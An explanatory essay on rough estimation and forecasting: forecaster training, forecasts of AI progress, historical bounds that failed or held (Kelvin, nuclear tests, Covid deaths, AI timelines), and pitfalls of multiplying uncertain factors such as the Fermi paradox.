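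The students then worked with a second simulation, in which detectors learn to recognise different pictures. It looks nothing like the first but follows the same principle, because each detector has to specialise without leaving the others idle. In experiments Goldstone and Ji Son published in 2005, students did best on the second simulation if the ants and food in the first had initially looked realistic and later turned into simple dots and patches. Apparently the realistic images helped students understand the rule, and removing the detail helped them see that it applied beyond ants.

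So people can transfer a principle between complex systems, at least within one laboratory session. But these students had first practised on a complex system, and a Fermi problem about piano tuners doesn't contain the principle they transferred. The result therefore supports teaching with simulations more than teaching with Fermi problems.

### Training forecasters

The best evidence that general training improves judgement about real complex systems comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Italy's prime minister resigning by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. The project randomly assigned its forecasters to take a training course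 or receive no training.

In the first year there were two courses, each lasting about 45 minutes:

- *Probability training* taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence.
- *Scenario training* taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and make sure that their probabilities didn't add up to more than 100%.

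The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If somebody gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5.

The next table shows the average scores over four tournament years, for people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year.

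| Year and course | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded with political science | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded with political science | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome the same probability would score 0.42 if that probability were about 54%, and 0.38 if it were about 56%. The gain per question is small, but the training took less than an hour, and its effect lasted for months and appeared in all four years. The questions covered wars, elections and financial crises, so the training worked on a wide range of subjects.

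However, the comparison group took no course, so some of the effect may have come from extra motivation. The table also leaves out people who answered few questions, and training might have affected who kept going. In the first two years, Mellers and colleagues found a benefit in their wider sample too, even after allowing for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

Practice without training seems to have done little. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans of the first year both scored 0.39. In the third, the untrained veterans scored 0.36, slightly worse than the newcomers' 0.33. Forecasters who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate, but they may simply have been keener or better informed. This suggests that making a lot of estimates may not be enough to improve, though these forecasters waited months for many of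 the answers, and people can check their answer to a Fermi problem within minutes.

### Did splitting play a part?

We can't tell from these trials whether practice in splitting a problem into simpler estimates improves judgement. Mellers and colleagues mention splitting as one of several promising methods from earlier research, but they don't list it among the contents of their probability course. It wasn't one of the ten principles in the later courses either. The most similar technique taught was the decision tree in scenario training, which breaks an event into steps whose probabilities the forecaster multiplies. Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training helped less than probability training, while in the table above the two did about equally well. Scenario training also included several other techniques, so neither result measures the effect of the trees.

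In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Only one principle, comparing the event with similar past events, was associated with significantly better accuracy. For example, a forecaster asked whether a president will lose office within a year might start with the share of similar presidents who did. Like Fermi estimation, this replaces a hunch with a rough number from general knowledge, but it needs only one ratio instead of a chain of factors. The association also doesn't prove that the principle improved accuracy, because questions with more obvious precedents may have been easier.

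A trial could settle the matter by giving everyone the same course and adding a lesson on splitting for half of them.

The tournament also left out the rare events that make complex systems most dangerous. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*, its organisers chose questions about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the benefits of training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested whether the project's methods can prepare teams for such events. This gap is serious because a system with a threshold may look stable for decades before it suddenly changes.

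### Forecasts of AI progress

The project's most accurate forecasters, the top 2% of the first year, became known as *superforecasters*. They stayed far ahead of everybody else in the second year, when they worked in teams. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence have since provided a test of how well such skill carries over to another subject.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

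An earlier tournament had a similar result. Superforecasters and experts, 169 in all, made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

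Superforecasters had proved their skill on political questions, but it didn't give them an advantage over experts in forecasting AI. AI development has strong feedback, since better systems attract investment and help to build their successors. If forecasting skill were completely general, superforecasters should have coped better with this feedback.

But the AI questions are only part of the record. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and superforecasters were closer:

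| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters (error ratio) | Experts (error ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 (1.7) | $3.50 (2.1) |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tons a year | 0.01 | 0.32 (32) | 0.60 (60) |

Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both fields, which helped their accuracy on climate technology and hurt it on AI. Forecasters who start from what has usually happened would produce this pattern, though the averages don't show that the superforecasters reasoned that way. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend.

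Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that a survey's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, for which the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

None of this shows that splitting a quantity into factors caused the superforecasters' misses. Superforecasters qualified by being accurate, not by taking a course in Fermi estimation, and the comparisons don't record whether they split the AI questions into factors. Experts also knew more about the subject, which might explain the whole difference. The misses were not independent either, because faster overall progress would raise the results on every test. If each pair of errors on four tests had a correlation of 0.5, the four would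 count as only 1.6 independent errors.

Todd also attributes some personal misses to causes unrelated to splitting. Todd had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. One reason was that Todd was unsure whether a recent acceleration would continue, and so forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another was a mistake about scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Practice with ratios might help people avoid the mistake about scale, so this case gives some support to Fermi training.

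### What might carry over, and what might not

The case that practice with simple estimates carries over to complex systems is strongest for checking answers. Someone who has learned to test extreme cases could check an answer to the store problem by supposing that nobody leaves. The number of people inside then never falls, so the store is fullest at the end, even if most people came in at the beginning. The store therefore needn't be fullest when people are entering fastest. This check requires no calculus, but students rarely try extreme cases without a good deal of practice.

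A general habit would also save the work of teaching people one subject at a time. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues make this point about calibration training, which is laborious to design separately for each specialised field. The Canadian intelligence analysts are a discouraging example, though, because improvement on ranges wasn't associated with improvement on true-or-false questions.

Practice with Fermi estimates may not improve judgement about complex systems, because the usual calculation multiplies factors as if each would stay the same when the others changed. That works for estimating how many piano tuners Chicago has now, but less well for estimating what would happen if a new college trained another 50. If 50 tuners share 50,000 tunings a year, the calculation implies that doubling their number would cut each tuner's share from 1,000 to 500. It uses the right quantities but leaves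 out how they affect one another. Tuners short of work might cut their prices, and owners might then have their pianos tuned more often. Some tuners would leave the trade, though perhaps only after a few bad years.

The second method of estimating American car sales, in the discussion of plausibility checks, had a similar weakness because it assumed the number of cars stays constant. If a total of 254 million cars grows by 2% a year, people must buy about 5 million more cars each year than they scrap.

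Compound growth causes larger errors. Suppose a lake has 100 fish and gains 20 in the first year. Adding 20 fish a year gives 300 after ten years. But if the number grows by 20% each year, because more fish have more young, there will be about 620. If the lake has food for only 400, both answers are wrong. An estimator could handle each case with simple arithmetic, but would first have to notice which one applied. Estimating how many fish the lake can feed would give an upper bound that rules out 620 without any model of how fish breed.

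Practice might even make matters worse. Cronin and colleagues note that schoolchildren practise proportional problems a lot, such as how many cups of water fill three buckets if two cups fill one. They suggest that this may strengthen the belief that everything is proportional, including a total and the flows into and out of it. Most Fermi problems are proportional too. Cronin and colleagues didn't test this suggestion. A trial of Fermi training should look for harm as well as benefit.

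A teacher could reduce that risk by continuing the exercise after the class has its estimate of 50 tuners. Pupils could double one factor, discuss which of the others would change and how quickly, and work out the number of tuners for each of the next five years. Keeping that running total would give them practice in tracking a quantity that carries over from year to year, as well as in multiplying factors.

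## When have rough bounds rested on a wrong model?

A range can allow for every input that seems doubtful and still miss the true value because something the estimator held fixed was wrong. Lord Kelvin's limits on the age of the Earth and the predicted power of an American hydrogen bomb both failed this way. Well-known estimates of Covid deaths and of the arrival of advanced AI each went wrong mainly because of one badly chosen number. Physicists at Los Alamos, however, calculated that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right.

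### The chance that the argument is flawed

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the event in question and A the case that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is

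10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would hardly change if the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion.

The formula also works for bounds. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of an upper bound if the model is right. There is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the true value is as likely to be above the bound as below it. The chance that it is above is

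0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.059

or about 6%, which is six times what the analyst stated.

Nobody knows how often such arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for serious errors that somebody notices, so the share with flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

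Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Before an American particle collider opened, physicists put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated bound.

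Physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence that the collider's collisions were safe, since cosmic rays cause similar ones all the time. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had so far escaped would be around to consider the question. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists had been right about the safety of the collisions.

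The formula's weak point is that P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is usually a guess. If it were one in a billion in the first example, the overall answer would also be about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula is therefore better for spotting a suspiciously small probability than for replacing it with a correct one.

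As with plausibility checks, a second argument helps only if it doesn't rest on the same doubtful assumption as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that both are flawed.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from the way its temperature rises with depth. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he assumed that the Earth had started as a uniformly hot solid and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. The longer such a body cools, the thicker its cool outer layer becomes, and the more slowly the temperature rises on the way down. Its age is

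T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

where T is the starting temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 7,000°F and G as 1°F per 50 feet. His results imply a κ of just under 400 square feet a year, based on measurements of rocks near Edinburgh. This gives 98 million years.

Kelvin knew that his inputs were rough. His estimate of the Earth's age depended on the square of its starting temperature, so a starting temperature of 10,000°F would have doubled the estimate to 200 million years. He also admitted to being "very ignorant" of the effects of high temperatures on the properties of rock. He therefore set wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years.

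The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, eleven times Kelvin's upper limit. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) reports that the best modern values for his inputs would still give only 24 to 96 million years. Better data led Kelvin further from the truth. By 1895, experiments had shown that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed, and the American geologist Clarence King had used them to lower the estimate to 24 million years, which is too low by a factor of about 190. Kelvin largely agreed with King in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*.

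John Perry, an engineer and former assistant to Kelvin, found the mistake in 1894 and published it in *Nature* in January 1895. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it does through solid rock at the surface. On that assumption, only about the outermost 100 kilometres could cool in 100 million years, and if the Earth were older, the temperature would rise with depth more slowly than it does. But if the deep interior can flow, it carries heat upwards and keeps the underside of the crust hot. Perry calculated that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, the measured temperatures would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

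Perry also tried a version without flow, in which the interior conducts heat better than the crust. According to Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, interior rock that conducted heat ten times as well as the crust would have made Kelvin's estimate 56 times as large. Kelvin replied with measurements showing that the conductivity of basalt and marble changed little with temperature, and that rock salt and quartz conducted heat less well when hot. His reply was fair on conduction but didn't address flow.

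Perry argued that Kelvin had no right to set an upper limit on the Earth's age if other believable conditions allowed a much older Earth. He didn't claim to know the age himself. In their correspondence, Kelvin conceded that underground heat alone might allow 4 billion years instead of 400 million. Even the lower limit would have satisfied most geologists, who wanted only about 100 million. But Kelvin didn't think Perry's conditions were likely, and he relied instead on a separate argument about the Sun.

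Kelvin thought that the Sun got its energy from its own material falling together under gravity, which could have kept it shining for at most 100 million years. The agreement between this figure and his estimate of the Earth's age made him more confident in both, but they were wrong for different reasons. The solar figure was wrong because the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody then knew about.

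Kelvin's main error about the Earth's age was to assume that heat could escape only by conduction, according to American Scientist and the planetary scientist Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*. The popular explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat as an example of a failed theory, is that he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the interior. According to American Scientist, radioactive heat would hardly have changed his result. It amounts to about half the heat now leaving the planet, but it comes from the whole mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's solid Earth, only heat from the outermost 100 kilometres, about 5% of the mantle, could have reached the surface in time.

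Kelvin can't be blamed for missing radioactivity in 1862. But Burchfield describes how the clergyman and geophysicist Osmond Fisher argued in 1881 that the crust rests on a layer that can flow, and that Kelvin's limits would fail if this were true. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed the Earth to be as rigid as steel. That was true over hours, but it didn't show how rock behaves over millions of years. Kelvin had demonstrated this distinction himself with shoemaker's wax, which seemed solid but let bullets sink through it over a year, though he missed the point when Perry reminded him of the wax.

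One geologist, William McGee, did publish limits that contained the Earth's true age. In 1893, he used large safety factors, which grew with the age of the rocks, and got a range of 10 million to 5 trillion years. His middle value, 6 billion, was too high by a factor of only 1.3. He had first published 15 billion, then found an arithmetical error. The range was too wide to settle the argument between Kelvin and the geologists, but it better reflected what either side could prove.

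### Two calculations about nuclear bombs

While the Manhattan Project was designing the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that its heat might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculations against this possibility in a 1946 report.

The physicists compared how fast hot nitrogen nuclei release energy through fusion and how fast hot air loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They found that the losses were always greater, and they called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the starting temperature rose, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their lowest figure, about 1.6.

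A margin of 1.6 would be alarming in an ordinary Fermi estimate, where a single factor is often off by more than that. But the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the number they knew least about, how readily nitrogen reacts, and had called their own assumptions "rather extravagant". The summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that reaching such temperatures would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than those planned. Even then, electrons in the hot air would lose further energy to light.

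The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, gave a simpler argument in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the material around an atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions around a bomb should therefore be even less frequent than in stars, which burn slowly. This argument needs far fewer numbers than the comparison of gains and losses, and an error in one would not necessarily affect the other.

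Later bombs were more than a thousand times as powerful as the one at Trinity, and none of them ignited the air. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to write about it if one had. Bethe's comparison with the stars doesn't depend on that evidence.

Los Alamos was less successful at predicting the yield of its own hydrogen bomb. For the Castle Bravo test, on 1 March 1954, the designers expected between 4 and 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew became so ill that one man died.

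The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron hits it. They understood nuclear physics well enough, but they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert and left out a reaction in which fast neutrons split it into tritium and another neutron. Ord and colleagues write that this neglected source contributed the bulk of the energy.

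The true yield was 1.9 times the upper limit and 2.5 times the middle of the range. That is a good result for a Fermi estimate, and Fermi's own figure for Trinity was off by a similar factor. The error was disastrous only because people's safety depended on the upper limit. A cruder calculation would have been safer. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so if the designers had assumed that all of it might react and scaled the yield in proportion, they would have got an upper limit of about 20 megatons. They could also have measured more carefully what fast neutrons do to lithium-7.

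### Ten thousand deaths

In March 2020, when the United States had few Covid tests, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *A fiasco in the making?* that governments were acting without reliable data. People have criticized him ever since for a Fermi estimate he included in the article.

Ioannidis started from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which everybody had been tested. Seven of the 700 infected people, or 1%, had died. Cruise passengers are older than most people, so he adjusted for age and got 0.125% for the American population. In a passage quoted on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, he added that with only seven deaths, the rate could be five times lower or higher. Some patients might also still die, and tourists might be healthier or sicker than other people of their age. He therefore widened the range to between 0.05% and 1%.

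Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* (2022) quotes the final step. Ioannidis took 0.3% as a mid-range guess and assumed that 1% of Americans, or 3.3 million people, would catch the virus:

3,300,000 × 0.003 = 9,900

The country passed 10,000 recorded deaths in early April, less than a month later. By the end of the year it had about 350,000.

Most of the error came from Ioannidis's assumption that 1% of people would be infected, for which he gave no range in that calculation. He gave the fatality rate a twentyfold range, but with 1% of people infected, even the top of that range produces only 33,000 deaths. At his middle rate of 0.3%, 350,000 deaths would require about 117 million infections, or 35% of the population.

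He could have tested that number without any new data. When 1% of people have had a new virus, 99% can still catch it, so immunity slows its spread by only about 1%. A growing epidemic will therefore keep growing unless people change their behaviour. Assuming 1% made sense only if he expected people to take strong precautions, but his essay questioned whether such precautions were justified.

His defenders reply that he was showing how wide the uncertainty was. According to *The Ioannidis Affair*, a sympathetic Scientific American article that later needed several corrections, he wrote that deaths might be as low as 10,000 or might approach the level of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Readers could still easily take the 10,000 as his best guess, even though he introduced it with "if", because he based it on what he described as a mid-range fatality rate and said he did not espouse the worst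 case.

Ioannidis later criticised other people's forecasts. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) collected failed predictions, including one that Tennessee would need 2,500 intensive-care beds, which was soon cut to 245. Errors that large support his complaint about the data in March, but they don't make 1% a better assumption.

A much firmer limit on the fatality rate soon came from New York City. By early May 2020, the city had counted about 19,000 confirmed and probable Covid deaths among its 8.4 million residents. No more than 8.4 million of them could have been infected, so the virus had killed at least

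19,000 ÷ 8,400,000 ≈ 0.23%

of those it infected there. At the bottom of Ioannidis's range, 0.05%, it could have killed at most 4,200 New Yorkers even if every one of them had caught it. His age-adjusted figure of 0.125% would have allowed 10,500.

This is close to a hard bound, one that follows from a count, because it requires no guess about how many people were infected. It does depend on doctors having attributed the deaths correctly. It is less firm for the rest of the country, since New York's hospitals were overwhelmed and other places had younger or older residents. It doesn't rule out 0.3%, the rate behind the 10,000 deaths, so someone who checked only that rate would have accepted the estimate.

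### When will transformative AI arrive?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody would build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do so, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when that much would be affordable.

Cotra answered the first part with several "biological anchors". Some were based on the computation a human brain performs, and the highest on all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. For the second part, she extrapolated spending, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same result with less computation. She recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the result was a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a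 median date of about 2050.

The evolution anchor looks like an upper bound, because evolution produced human intelligence. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* recommended using the whole report to set bounds. He noted that, on Cotra's projections, repeating all of evolution's computation would be affordable by 2100. He put the probability of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

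He put the chance at two in three, so he didn't regard the anchor as a hard bound. Enough computation doesn't guarantee success, because developers also need suitable data and a way to train the system, which Karnofsky says could be very difficult. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, an online reply to a later defence of the report, makes a harsher criticism. More than 90% of the evolutionary total comes from nematodes, tiny worms. The reply argues that the amount of computation in worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces such a number deserves little trust elsewhere.

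Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, held roughly the same view. He objected that averaging guesses about a process nobody understands will not produce a good estimate. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, so he thought AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

In 2022, Cotra also raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to 2040. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and the possibility of training AI on short tasks instead of long ones.

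In the newest review of the forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames a different part of the model, its assumption about how fast algorithms improve. Computation adjusted for better algorithms had been growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected. Her estimates of spending and prices were fairly accurate, but she had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3.

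A small difference in yearly growth has a large effect over a long distance. Alexander describes the gap that AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, the time required would be:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
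| Actual growth | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting one number removes nearly all of the error. By comparison, a tenfold error in the computation required would shift the date by less than two years at Cotra's rate of growth.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered this rate because she expected progress to be faster on a well-defined test than towards transformative AI. Later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the old test, while many remained for the newest systems.

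Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, who criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for efficiency growth and price declines. This made its results too certain. The model gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as the median that forecasters favoured by early 2026.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one input was bad, because a related model with the corrected figures gives 2030. According to the reply, however, part of the speed-up came from letting AI systems compute for longer while they answer a question, which the model left out. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count as the new approach Yudkowsky predicted. Commenters on the reply also disagree about this.

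The table supports Alexander's explanation of why the forecast was late. It doesn't show that the method works, because he compares the corrected date with other forecasters' current expectations, not with the actual arrival date of transformative AI. The evolution anchor hasn't failed as an upper bound. The model put too little probability on early dates, and an upper bound on the computation required can't prevent that.

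### Why the atmosphere calculation held

The failed ranges allowed for error in some inputs but not in the assumptions that were wrong. Kelvin varied the temperature and properties of rock but assumed that heat moved only by conduction. The Castle Bravo designers gave a range for the yield but assumed that only one lithium isotope would contribute to it. Ioannidis varied the fatality rate but held the share of people infected at 1%. Cotra varied the computation required over many orders of magnitude but assumed a single rate of algorithmic progress. The disputed ceiling on lung-cancer deaths had the same weakness, because it assumed that no death could have more than two causes.

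Caution alone does not keep a bound from resting on a wrong model. Kelvin wrote in 1895 that he had chosen a high starting temperature because he was anxious not to make the Earth too young, but his mistake was about how the heat moved. The Los Alamos physicists, by contrast, exaggerated the reactivity of nitrogen, which was the least certain part of their argument and could have overturned it.

They could also compare their result with something that already existed. The nuclear reactions in a star include any that physicists have overlooked. The count of deaths in New York likewise includes every way in which the virus killed people, whether or not anybody had modelled it. Kelvin's calculation about the Sun lacked this advantage because it was another model with its own missing mechanism.

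These differences are easier to see in hindsight, and the cases are a selected sample. Historians write about Kelvin because he was famous and wrong, and nobody writes books about the many rough limits that held. Critics are selected too, and people remember Perry because he was right about the interior, although his suggestion that hot rock conducts heat better failed when Kelvin tested it. To learn how often bounds fail, researchers would have to collect all the bounds published in a field over some period, before knowing which had held, and count the failures.

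## What goes wrong when rough estimates are multiplied into probabilities or used to rank options?

A product of best guesses doesn't show how likely a very different result is. Splitting a possible event into many steps tends to make it look too unlikely. When options are ranked by their estimates, part of the top option's lead is usually due to error. There are proposed corrections for all three problems, but their inputs are often guesses too.

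### The middle value and the average

Suppose a city estimates a repair at £1 million by multiplying five factors, and the result is typically off by a factor of 4.7. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the cost is *log-normal*. The estimate is then the median, with the true cost equally likely to be above or below it. The average is higher because an overrun can be much larger than a saving. A cost 4.7 times the estimate adds £3.7 million, while a cost 4.7 times smaller saves less than £0.8 million.

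For a log-normal quantity, the average divided by the median is

e^(σ² ÷ 2)

where σ is the natural logarithm of the typical error. For a factor of 4.7, σ is 1.55 and the average is 3.3 times the median. A city with hundreds of such repairs should therefore budget £3.3 million for each, although 78% of them will cost less than that.

The gap between the average and the median grows quickly with the error. The average is only 1.3 times the median when the typical error is a factor of 2, but nearly 40 times the median when it is a factor of 15. At that point the average depends almost entirely on rare, enormous values, which estimators know least about.

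### An empty galaxy

In 1950, Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this puzzle, known as the *Fermi paradox*, comes from treating best guesses as if they were certain.

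"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented example. The chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100. If the chance at each star were one in a billion, the probability of an empty galaxy would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

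But when Sandberg and colleagues had a computer draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations was still 100, because some draws produced thousands, but the median was only about 9. The galaxy can be empty without any single factor being extreme. If all nine are 0.06 instead of 0.1, the product is a hundred times smaller, and the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 1.

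They then applied the same method to the *Drake equation*, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

| Factor | Range used |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those on which life begins | From almost 0 to 1 |
| Share of those with intelligent life | 0.001 to 1 |
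| Share of those that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Multiplying the middle values on a logarithmic scale gives about 2,000 civilisations. The average across the simulations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, which would make it unsurprising that we see no other civilisations.

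Most of this result comes from the paper's assumption about the origin of life. The paper assumes that the rate at which life begins is log-normal, with a median of one origin per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That assumption alone implies a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the chance would be about 2%.

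Critics have objected that this way of modelling the factor is unusual and that other reasonable choices bring the paradox back. They add that most of the factors are shares, which can't exceed 1, so wide uncertainty about them mostly lowers the answer. Sandberg and colleagues anticipated such criticism, saying that they chose a generous median and that raising it by ten orders of magnitude would make little difference. That is true, since the 42% would fall only to 34%, but it doesn't justify a width of 50 orders of magnitude. They base that width on how little chemists know about the volume of suitable material on a young planet and the speed of the reactions.

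Their second method doesn't depend on their own choice of width. They took other researchers' published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each factor, and multiplied them. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. But this method treats the factors as unrelated, and researchers who are optimistic about one factor may be optimistic about the others.

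The 38% therefore mostly reflects one poorly understood factor. The 30% from published estimates better supports the paper's main point, that the expected number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that none exist.

### How often is an estimate wildly wrong?

A bell curve may understate how often extreme values occur. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* (2025), Lobo and Yao analysed more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets, and measured how often somebody disagreed strongly with the consensus. They fitted curves with a shape parameter that is 2 for a bell curve and lower for curves with *fat tails*, in which extreme values are more common. For most data sets, the parameter was between 0.9 and 1.6.

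With a shape of 1, about one estimate in 290 falls four or more standard deviations from the middle, compared with about one in 16,000 on a bell curve. The shape also affects the advice to widen ranges after the fact. Ranges that contain the true value half the time would have to be 3.3 times as wide to reach 90% with a shape of 1, compared with 2.4 times as wide on a bell curve.

Experts make enormous errors too. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) covers 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. On one question, the average of a panel's best guesses was off by eight orders of magnitude. The average error across forecasts did not stabilize as Cooke included more of them, because more huge errors kept appearing. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke concludes that analysts should ask each expert for a probability distribution and combine those instead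 of averaging single guesses.

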